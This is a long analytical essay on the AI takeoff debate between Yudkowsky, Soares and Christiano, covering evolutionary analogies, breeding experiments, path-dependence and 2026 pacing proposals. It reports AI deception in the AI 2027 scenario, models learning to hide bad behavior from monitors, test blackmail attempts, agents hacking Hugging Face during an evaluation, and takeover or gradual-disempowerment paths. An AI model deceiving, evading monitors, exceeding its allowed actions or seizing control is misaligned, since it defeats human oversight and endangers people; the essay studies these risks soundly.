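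*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in this argument. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had favored the accumulation of culture all along. That depends on whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at learning from one another. If so, a breeder selecting chimpanzees for culture might have produced the change millions of years before it evolved. If nothing short of a nearly human brain would have worked, the breeder would have seen the same sudden jump. The second claim is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AIs more capable, which would be false if they neglected a simple change because it didn't help at first.

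Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had shown only that AI could differ from evolution, and had then set aside the one known case and returned to smooth progress as the default without deriving it from anything. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10 percent as much as Amazon. He also allowed that AI might reach general ability more smoothly than evolution did, and thought that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts an AI's numbers during training, already leaned somewhat that way. The human case shows that a leap is possible, but it is a single case with a different cause, so it gives little idea of how probable a leap is in AI.

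### Elephants, dinosaurs and brain size

A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed what had changed in the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence came mainly from brain size, larger animals should have become intelligent first, because extra brain tissue is a relatively small burden on a large body. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and dinosaurs had far longer to evolve big ones. He concluded that our ancestors had better "algorithms", meaning ways of organizing a brain that made additional neurons worth having.

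Christiano guessed that the number of neurons was the main difference between chimpanzees and humans. He noted that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans appeared, and that an elephant needs much of its brain to run its body. Neuron counts support his point about elephants. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, where humans have about 16 billion. Elephants are therefore not clear evidence against the importance of neuron count.

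Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way. This weakens the original example, which placed the leap after the split from chimpanzees. If the important innovations came tens of millions of years earlier, in small and unimpressive animals, and a long period of growth followed, evolution looks much more like Christiano's account of technology.

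Yudkowsky still expected that many genetic changes to brain circuits had accompanied the growth of human brains. He said that if our ancestors had just added more of the same and got predictable returns, intelligence would be "less scary". He also said that if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new design, that would favor his view of human evolution, and that this evidence could come before superintelligence.

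They also disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky thought that five million years ago, and again one million years ago, a forecaster who expected smooth returns on investment would have dismissed the idea of brains overtaking evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, the same forecaster would have said that handaxes did not compare with livers or wasp stings. Christiano answered that the acceleration was obvious by then. He argued that brains had been changing quickly for millions of years and culture for hundreds of thousands, so a forecaster could have expected something enormous within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky complained that the right trend is easy to pick out afterwards. But if Christiano is right about the record, the rise of humans was sudden only relative to the pace of genetic change.

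### Natural selection and research spending

In a November 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky told Christiano that the rise of humans looked like one corporation winning an entire market with no competition. Christiano replied that humans did have competitors, but they were tens of millions of years behind. He agreed that this looked more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own, but he did not think it was good evidence about companies, because companies can raise huge sums and hire large numbers of people to work on similar projects, and natural selection has no equivalent.

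Yudkowsky then imagined an investor who manages the evolution of cheetahs, can copy other species and wants faster runners. This investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, because humans were slower than cheetahs until they built vehicles, very late in their history. General intelligence may look like a poor investment until there is a great deal of it. If AI follows the same pattern, companies could invest heavily in specialized systems while a small project builds the general one, without facing the intense competition that Christiano expects to smooth out progress.

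Christiano accepted most of the story but thought it left out the important step. He compared an AI that works as a better robot to a human who outruns a cheetah. He cared more about when AI starts to replace the people who design robots, and above all the people who design AI. Evolution has no counterpart to this, since natural selection could not use early human brains to improve itself. Christiano expected mediocre general AI to be extremely valuable for research years before any AI could take over the world, and therefore to attract investment. Yudkowsky said that if AI was replacing human designers, the world was about to end or had already ended. They disagree about how long the period of AI-assisted research will last, and the cheetah example doesn't settle that.

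Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on what they learned through language and teaching, knowledge grew far faster than genes could change. AI developers already carry text, code and experimental results from one generation of systems to the next, so AI cannot make a comparable gain by starting to pass on knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap, but it might still make a different one, for example if millions of copies of a system could learn continuously and instantly share everything they learned.

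### Ice cream and contraception

The lesson about goals matters more for the forecast of extinction. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves. It gave people desires that had this effect in their ancestors' environment, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce, and a desire for sex, which led to children. People then invented ice cream, which combines sugar and fat as almost no wild food does, and contraception. The birth control pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and more than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to sustain their populations without immigration.

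Yudkowsky and Soares draw two conclusions about AI from this. The first, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, is that an AI's eventual preferences are "practically impossible to predict" from its training. The second is that those preferences will almost certainly not be the ones its makers intended. The second conclusion needs its own argument, because being unable to predict a result is no reason to expect a bad one. If half the tickets in a raffle win, for example, no one can predict whether a particular ticket will win, but there is no reason to expect it to lose.

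Nothing in the human genome represents the idea of reproductive success, and people took many thousands of years to think of it. Natural selection could therefore only build in desires for more immediate things, such as sweetness. An observer who understood this could have predicted that these desires would stop serving reproduction once people became clever enough to change their surroundings, even without foreseeing inventions such as ice cream. So it can be reasonable to predict a mismatch without predicting its details.

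But the prediction relied on the mind being unable to represent the goal that selection favored, and on its circumstances later changing a great deal. A superintelligence would certainly change its circumstances. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that the first condition already fails for present AI, because a language model can explain reproductive success, or what its developers want, better than most people can. The essay concedes that a system can understand a goal without adopting it. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that training will not make a system adopt the goal it understands, but the human example no longer supports this, since early humans had no concept of reproductive success to adopt as a goal.

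The size of the mismatch also matters. Most people still want children, and the human population has grown from a few million at the beginning of farming to more than eight billion, so people have so far been very successful at copying their genes. Reliable contraception has existed for only two or three generations, and natural selection has hardly had time to respond to it. Human evolution is still under way, and nobody knows where it will end up. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could prevent any later correction, whereas people cannot prevent natural selection from correcting them. That answer depends on how much power the AI gains, and evolution provides no evidence about that.

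Yudkowsky told Christiano that he often has to explain why humans turning out fairly nice does not mean AIs will. He may be right, since humans evolved in groups where kindness was often an advantage. But if we can infer little about AI from human kindness because its causes were particular to human evolution, critics can ask whether the same is true of humans' indifference to spreading their genes.

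### Breeding as the closer analogy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training an AI, because developers can shape the training deliberately. He preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might not break down until it produced people with abilities far beyond ours.

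*The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, reaches a similar view by asking how closely different processes match Darwin's theory. The more that intelligent agents direct selection, the less it resembles natural selection, and the paper compares AI development to domestication. Developers can select for docility even in a highly competitive market. The comparison holds only while people do the selecting, and *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

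Dogs are the usual evidence for the breeding analogy. The essay on selective breeding notes that they have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of stress hormones and stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves do. It also gives a hypothetical failure, in which a superintelligent dog could love its owners and still replace humanity with owners who play more.

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting silver foxes in Russia for tameness alone, breeding only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation. His colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999) reported that 18 percent of the pups belonged to the tamest class by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. Along with the tameness they selected for, the breeders got floppy ears and patchy coats, which they had not selected for, although the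 founding foxes may already have carried some of these traits.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to Christiano's objection in two ways. First, developers shape only the behavior they test, so an AI may have a strange trait that goes unnoticed until it matters. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, offered the tiger's fur as an example from evolution. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection worked on what deer could see and left everything else free to vary. Second, breeders start with a familiar animal that can vary only so much, and even they produced pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI starts as a set of random numbers and could vary in far more ways.

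A critic answered that tigers are well hidden from deer. Selection fully produced the trait it acted on, so the example suggests that developers will get the traits they select for, along with some odd ones. A pug's breathing problems are a serious defect but don't make the pug dangerous, so it takes a further argument to show that an AI's odd traits would kill everyone.

The other reply is that an AI might hide its aims, which the breeding record does not rule out. A fox cannot work out that it is in a breeding program and act tame until it is released, whereas a human could, and an advanced AI might. Christiano's thought experiment is a fairer comparison than the foxes because it is about humans, but nobody has run it. The breeding analogy is strong evidence that deliberate selection can change behavior in an intended direction, but much weaker evidence about minds that understand they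 are being selected.

### How finely training can shape a mind

Barnett and colleagues object instead that evolution had very coarse control over what people want. It acts only on the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every number in an AI's network. The human genome has about three billion letters and can hold about six billion bits of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has roughly one bit for every 16,000 of them. Growth and experience determine the rest of the brain's wiring. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to designing a learning program and then leaving it to learn. They think that learning within a lifetime is a better model for gradient descent, and that its results are fairly predictable. For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

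The moral example is less helpful than it seems, because children have an evolved readiness to learn from the people around them, and an AI starts without it. A chimpanzee raised in the same community would not acquire that community's views on lending. The point about control is better, but even very fine control over behavior in training doesn't rule out goals that affect behavior only in new situations.

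Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that natural selection could not weed out a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can invent situations and penalize an AI for behaving badly in them. This works for any temptation that developers can foresee and simulate convincingly. It helps less with options that only a superintelligence would discover, or with a real chance to take over the world, which nobody can safely offer as a test.

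According to the same essay, Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to do worse than natural selection because it is blunter and favors simplicity less. A small genome has to rely on a few general rules, but a huge network could store many separate habits that fit the training and fail outside it. Critics reply that training favors simple solutions for other reasons, so it does not pick at random among all the systems that would pass developers' tests. If so, the result may be more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, though this would be good news only if the simplest solution were acceptable to people.

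### The sex ratio

Biologists do have cases in which they can forecast an outcome without its path. The best known is the roughly equal number of males and females in many species, which Ronald Fisher explained in 1930. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so all the males together have exactly as many offspring as all the females together. If males are scarce, each has more offspring on average, and parents who tend to produce sons will have more grandchildren. Genes for producing sons then spread until males are no longer scarce. With m as the share of males, a son's expected number of offspring, divided by a daughter's, is

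(1 − m) / m

| Share of males | Offspring per son, relative to a daughter |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983) called this an "equilibrium explanation". It explains why a population has equal numbers of males and females without describing how the population got there, because almost any starting ratio would have led to the same result. This is a precise, respectable version of the kind of claim the discontinuity side wants to make about superintelligence.

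Fisher's argument sets a demanding standard for forecasts of where AI ends up, because it identifies a force that pushes the sex ratio toward one half from either direction and disappears there. Biologists can also observe that force before the ratio reaches one half. Conover and Van Voorhees (1990) kept populations of a small fish, the Atlantic silverside, at temperatures that made one sex much rarer than the other. Over the following generations, the rarer sex became more common until the numbers were about even.

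The equilibrium sex ratio also depends on how the animals mate. In 1967 William Hamilton showed that the argument for an even sex ratio fails when brothers compete with each other for mates, as in some parasitic wasps. In the simplest version of his model, if n mothers lay eggs in one place and their offspring mate only there, the stable share of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25 percent for two mothers and 45 percent for ten. Biologists can therefore predict the sex ratio without knowing a population's history, but they do need to know its mating system. Tarsney's argument about power is limited in a similar way, because it depends on whether an AI has rivals.

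### Bacteria and yeast

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. Every day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little sugar, and the bacteria double six to seven times before the sugar runs out. It also freezes samples, which it can later revive to compete against their descendants.

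All 12 populations improved along similar curves. By 50,000 generations they were growing, on average, about 70 percent faster than their ancestor in direct competition. Their mutations were less alike. Tenaillon and colleagues (2016) found that about half of the protein-changing mutations in populations with normal mutation rates fell in only 57 genes, about 2 percent of all genes, but different populations rarely had exactly the same mutation.

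A biologist could have forecast faster growth in Lenski's long-term E. coli experiment without knowing which mutations would cause it, which supports the discontinuity side. But the experiment also supports gradualists, because Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found that a simple curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the next 30,000 well. The path of the bacteria's fitness was therefore as easy to forecast as its later value. The curve also has no upper limit, so the experiment has no endpoint to forecast.

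The flasks contain citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population began to feed on it, which no other population has done. They were bad at it for some 1,500 generations, or about seven months, and then improved, and the population grew several times larger. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to test whether this would happen again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples from the same population did produce new citrate users, so an earlier mutation must have made the change more likely.

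A forecast based on the population's fitness curve would have missed the most important event in its future, which supports Yudkowsky's warning about trends. But the outcome depended on a particular history, which counts against forecasts that ignore the path. The seven months of poor performance also fit Christiano's expectation that a new ability will be mediocre before it is great. A later result fits his view too. Citrate use had looked like a rare accident when nobody was selecting for it, but Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected for it directly and obtained 46 independent strains that had it, with the first steps taking as few as 12 generations.

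In a larger experiment on yeast, fitness was much more repeatable than the mutations that produced it. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) took 64 closely related strains, started ten populations from each and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations. Strains that began with lower fitness gained more, so starting fitness helped predict improvement. The team also sequenced 104 of the evolved yeasts and found that a strain's starting genes had little effect on which mutations it acquired.

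Applying these results to AI requires deciding whether an AI's goals are more like fitness or more like the details that fitness leaves open. An earlier experiment with Lenski's bacteria clarifies the choice. Travisano and colleagues (1995) started three new populations from each of the 12 populations and fed them a different sugar for 1,000 generations. The 36 new populations reached similar fitness whatever their history. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, still depended heavily on chance and on each population's ancestry.

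If training selects for an AI's goals as directly as the flask selects for growth, AIs from separate developers should end up with similar goals, which could well be the intended ones. If many different goals earn the same score in training, goals are more like cell size and depend on each system's history. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be right that nobody can predict the goals from the training, but some histories might turn out much better than others.

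## Whether the outcome depends on the path

If some ways of training an AI are much safer than others, forecasting the outcome requires knowing which ones developers will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares can skip that question only if disaster is about equally likely on every path.

Extinction could be equally likely on every path without being very likely. Someone who put it at 20 percent on every path would be as indifferent to the path as Yudkowsky is. He therefore has to show both that the risk is similar on every path and that it is high. *Success without dignity*, an essay that disagrees with him, gives humanity a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent one barely grows. It draws on two success stories, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and one with a more abrupt takeoff.

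### "Everyone still dies"

In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky was willing to grant several gradual scenarios. In one, crude AI persuades voters to open their borders. In another, a company makes a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before anyone builds general AI. He responded to both with "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

This answers Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, since the economy could double in four years without anyone learning how to give an AI the right goals. But gradualists also expect people to learn something in those years, and Yudkowsky needed a separate argument against that.

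His argument was about early warnings. Before any AI understands its situation well enough to plan around its operators, he wrote, some "little AI" will partly understand it and avoid a few things the operators would notice and dislike. He expected the operators to be delighted that it knew what not to do. In a better-run world they would recognize the danger, back off and try to align the system, but they would fail, and then either they or somebody else would go ahead anyway. He expected little help from a frightened public. Covid had frightened people too, yet regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of what they needed.

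The delighted operators have made a shallow fix. If developers penalize every fault they catch, they may teach an AI to avoid getting caught. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may not want to train a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. So at least some of the people Yudkowsky expected to make this mistake know about it.

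A warning can prevent disaster only if somebody notices it, the developers find more than a shallow fix, and their competitors hold back in the meantime. If each step has a 37 percent chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is about 5 percent. Yudkowsky can therefore be extremely pessimistic without calling any single step hopeless. But if each step has a 60 percent chance, the chance of all three is 22 percent, and disaster is no longer nearly certain.

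The claim that somebody else will proceed is also a forecast about the path. It depends on how many organizations can build superintelligence, how far behind the leader they are, and whether governments can stop them. Yudkowsky, who claims no special knowledge of how governments will respond, could say he is only assuming that they will do about as badly as they did with Covid. That is a reasonable guess, but governments have sometimes done much better, such as when they phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

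A partial test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the hack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons for deciding that companies must slow down. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with no worse aims could take over the entire internet.

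A warning did come while people could still recover from it, and it changed the mind of the head of a leading AI company. That is a better outcome than Yudkowsky's account suggests. But OpenAI took months to notice the message board, and the leading companies kept building more capable models. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

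### Losing control without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden takeoff or an AI that sets out to seize power. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers and customers, so both have had to give some weight to what people want. As AI takes over the work, any company or agency that replaces its people gains an advantage over those that don't. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI can neglect its citizens, much as some oil states do, and can use AI to shape what they read and believe. At some point, people find that they can no longer reverse the process.

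*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a similar conclusion from more optimistic assumptions. In its scenario, AI starts out more or less aligned or controlled, defensive technology makes a runaway system harder to build, and the Earth becomes a protected zone. But the AIs run an economy and coordinate in ways that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. The essay's moderately confident guess is that those humans die out within a few decades.

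One objection is that people with trustworthy advisers much cleverer than themselves would foresee this. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that foresight is not enough if whoever holds back loses to a competitor. But they propose remedies, including limits on how much influence AI systems may accumulate, so they do not regard the outcome as fixed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow path to the bad outcome that the discontinuity side predicts, even if alignment goes fairly well. This doesn't add support for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, even though the outcome is the same. If a doctor predicts that a patient will die of cancer within the year and a bus kills the patient first, the death isn't evidence about the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from how training shapes an AI's goals, while Kulveit and colleagues reason from how institutions treat people they no longer need. Either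 argument could be right if the other were wrong, so each forecast needs its own evidence.

The possibility of losing control gradually raises the total risk on a slow path. Suppose a slow path carries a 30 percent risk that a misaligned AI takes over, and that people gradually lose control in 40 percent of the cases where none does. The total risk of losing control is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 percent. Anyone who uses gradual loss of control to argue that the slow path's risk is closer to the fast path's must defend the 40 percent figure, and arguments about training won't support it.

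The two endings also differ, because people who have lost their influence might live on for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but it would not confirm a forecast of extinction. The remedies differ too, since solving alignment would remove much of the danger of a takeover but might do little about governments that no longer need their citizens. However, competition between companies and countries makes both dangers worse, so a treaty that restrained it could reduce both.

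### What slower progress might buy

Gradualists think developers can practice on weaker systems. A method for keeping an AI honest may have a flaw that shows up only when the AI becomes more capable. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find the flaw while it still does little harm, fix the method and try again. Shah and colleagues rely on this. They write that if AI jumped in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, there would very likely be some major problem that nobody had foreseen. They do not expect such a jump, so they plan for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and defer the rest.

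Their assumption is about the size of the steps, not the time between them. They expect no large jump in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, but they explicitly allow for AI research that speeds itself up until very little calendar time remains. Ten generations of AI could arrive a year apart or a week apart, with equally small steps between them. Developers might be able to test their methods on every generation in either case, but no legislature could pass a law between systems that arrive a week apart. "Gradual" can therefore mean small steps or enough time to respond, and a path may offer only one of these.

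In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes him as putting the chance of disaster at 50 percent if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms, so he evidently thinks a different path would lower that risk.

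A second benefit of a longer takeoff would be help from AI. Supervising a system gets harder the further it surpasses people, so Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to oversee AI. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will work out a solution during takeoff. AI agents can already do some research of this kind on small models. This approach would work only if there is a period when AIs can solve problems that people can't but are still safe enough to trust with the work. If the AIs are misaligned, they may give people a solution with a flaw that nobody can find. A longer takeoff gives people more time to check for flaws, but they may still be unable to find them.

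Institutions need calendar time to pass laws, carry out inspections and secure AI models against theft. Patel reports Christiano's argument that developers should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of takeoff, and American developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A slow path therefore helps less if the leading developer can't risk stopping when it sees a warning sign. A slow path also gives rivals time to catch up, and a developer with a shrinking lead has less time to take precautions.

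*The Problem* is a 2025 statement of MIRI's pessimistic position. In the discussion below it, a participant who was apparently one of its authors conceded that slow progress gives control research, which aims to keep even a misaligned AI from doing harm, a better chance of working. The participant still expected that the work might be too rushed and sloppy to save anyone. But if slow progress improves the chances at all, the outcome depends on the path, though possibly only a little.

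### One vote, two endings

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has two endings that depend on a single decision. In the story, the leading American company finds evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving it. An oversight committee of company and government officials must choose between continuing to use the system, which would keep the company ahead of China, and slowing down to investigate.

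In one ending, the committee presses on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, people gradually hand over control, and in 2030 the AIs kill them with biological weapons. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, uncovers the deception and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

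The two endings of AI 2027 share the same technology, rivalry and misaligned AI until the committee votes. If both endings are realistic, someone who knew all of that but not how the committee would vote could not forecast the outcome. The scenario clearly rejects path-independence, but it is fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that the happier ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. In their version, the company might slow down, investigate and build its new systems, and everyone would still die a year later.

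Lifland (2026), one of the scenario's writers, has since said in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown rather than a short pause. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

### The paths that Yudkowsky and Soares exempt

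Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the outcome as depending on the path to some extent, since their campaign for a halt would make little sense if every available future ended the same way. The simplest exception is a future in which nobody builds superintelligence, which their forecast doesn't cover because it is conditional on someone building it.

Another exception is a long halt followed by careful construction. MIRI's proposed treaty is set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would stop dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. *The Problem*, like the book, limits its forecast to something like present methods, and the argument about training may not apply to whatever replaces them.

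In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky allowed for a third exception, in which developers have aligned an AI capable of transforming the world. If they had any sense, he wrote, they would hold it back until they could use it to prevent the world's destruction. The first powerful AI would then protect people from later ones. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would manage this, but whether it happens depends on who builds such an AI first and how careful they are.

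These exceptions leave a narrower claim, that disaster is nearly certain on every path where developers build superintelligence without first understanding AI far better than they do now. Christiano could accept much of that. He hopes people will come to understand AI better during takeoff, by working on the systems they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building and gain that understanding first. So the dispute over path-independence is largely about how much people can learn about a superintelligence from its weaker predecessors, and whether they can learn it fast enough.

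### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals from 2026 assume that people can learn a good deal as AI develops. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers wanted society to have the option of slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the statement and Anthropic endorsed it.

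Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the outcome depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make the risk very small with the right choices. He says he has long disagreed with the idea, which people sometimes hold, that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

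The same month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI Wants Limits on How Much Smarter than People AI Can Get* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal turns the gradualists' practice on weaker systems into a rule. It has the same weakness, because safeguards that work just below a limit have to keep working just above it.

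All of these people run or work for companies that profit from building AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei has to believe excellent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest more than he argues for it.

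Even if the path matters, a small change to it may not matter much. Lifland's modeling suggests that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would gain about two weeks if kept up throughout takeoff. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

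Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, then corrected that to 85 after reading the November plan. Häggström himself advises stopping the car. The comparison is a good one because how much a lower speed helps depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, with one second to react, a car needs about 70 meters to stop from 90 km/h, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. A driver who can see 40 meters ahead will go over the edge at 90 or 85 but not at 50, while one who can barely see past the windshield will go over at any of these speeds.

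Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, extra time to study models would be more useful now than three years ago, which is another way the path could matter.

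*Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes Soares's complaint that an earlier essay by Amodei was "softpedaling", with a single line on loss of control buried deep in the text. MIRI wants much more, as can be seen in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It would last until development is safe, with no fixed waiting period.

### What would settle it

People who disagree about AI risk often agree about the present. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about questions such as how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover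 from failures. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks people could not recover from the worst failures.

As a first step, Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and Christiano on the other could estimate the chance of extinction on the same few paths, such as ten years of gradual progress without a treaty and a ten-year halt followed by careful construction. The gap between Yudkowsky and Soares's two estimates would show how much more they expect people to learn if building stops. If both sides gave similar estimates for the halt but very different ones for gradual progress, their disagreement would be mainly about what happens under gradual progress.

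Some of this disagreement can be tested. Developers could test whether fixes are shallow by training a model out of certain kinds of misbehavior and checking whether other kinds, left untrained, also disappear. They could test whether practice carries over by taking a method that works on one generation of AI, recording how well they expect it to work on the next, and repeating this for several generations without changing the method. Accurate predictions would favor the gradualists, while repeated abrupt failures at points nobody had predicted would favor Yudkowsky. Governments could test whether they can detect and stop a secret training run, which bears on whether somebody else will always proceed.

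None of these experiments could give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so a method could work for ten generations of AI and then fail on the first one that people cannot switch off.

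## Whether today's systems are evidence about superintelligence

A method that worked on earlier generations of AI can be trusted on the next one only if the next one resembles them in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky doubts that it will. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested testing an AI's alignment proposals on something small first. Yudkowsky replied that an AI too weak to kill anyone "does not exhibit the same phenomena as the things that can kill you". He compared the plan to handing all your money to a manager who shows you a toy model and promises that the real strategy works the same way.

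If he is right that behavior doesn't carry over to superintelligence, he has a good reason to say little about the years before it, since they would be poor evidence about the outcome. But then he can't cite those years as support either, and a model that attempts blackmail in a test is no more informative than one that behaves perfectly. If behavior does carry over, both models are informative, and a good theory of how training shapes goals should have predicted their behavior.

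In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, a participant who sided with Yudkowsky responded to a critic who had said that chatbots mostly do what people ask, unlike the literal-minded genies in MIRI's early examples. The participant argued that ChatGPT is evidence against a forecast about self-improving superintelligence only if later systems will be designed like it. Someone replied that they will be, because they will also be neural networks that need a great deal of computing power, and human concepts will motivate them when they start improving themselves. The person who wrote this reply later withdrew it because it might have misdescribed MIRI's older ideas, but the part about neural networks doesn't depend on that history. Two years later, the leading systems are still large neural networks that learn first from human text.

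Today's models can be evidence about superintelligence even if we doubt that their behavior will carry over to it, but the evidence is weaker. Suppose that, if behavior carries over, a model today has an 80 percent chance of behaving well when superintelligence will be friendly and a 20 percent chance when it will be hostile. If behavior doesn't carry over, the chance is 50 percent either way. After seeing good behavior, someone certain of carry-over should multiply the odds of a friendly superintelligence by 4. Someone who gives carry-over an even chance should multiply them by about 1.9, and someone who gives it one chance in ten by about 1.1. In this example, bad behavior divides the odds by the same factors.

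### Why behavior might not carry over

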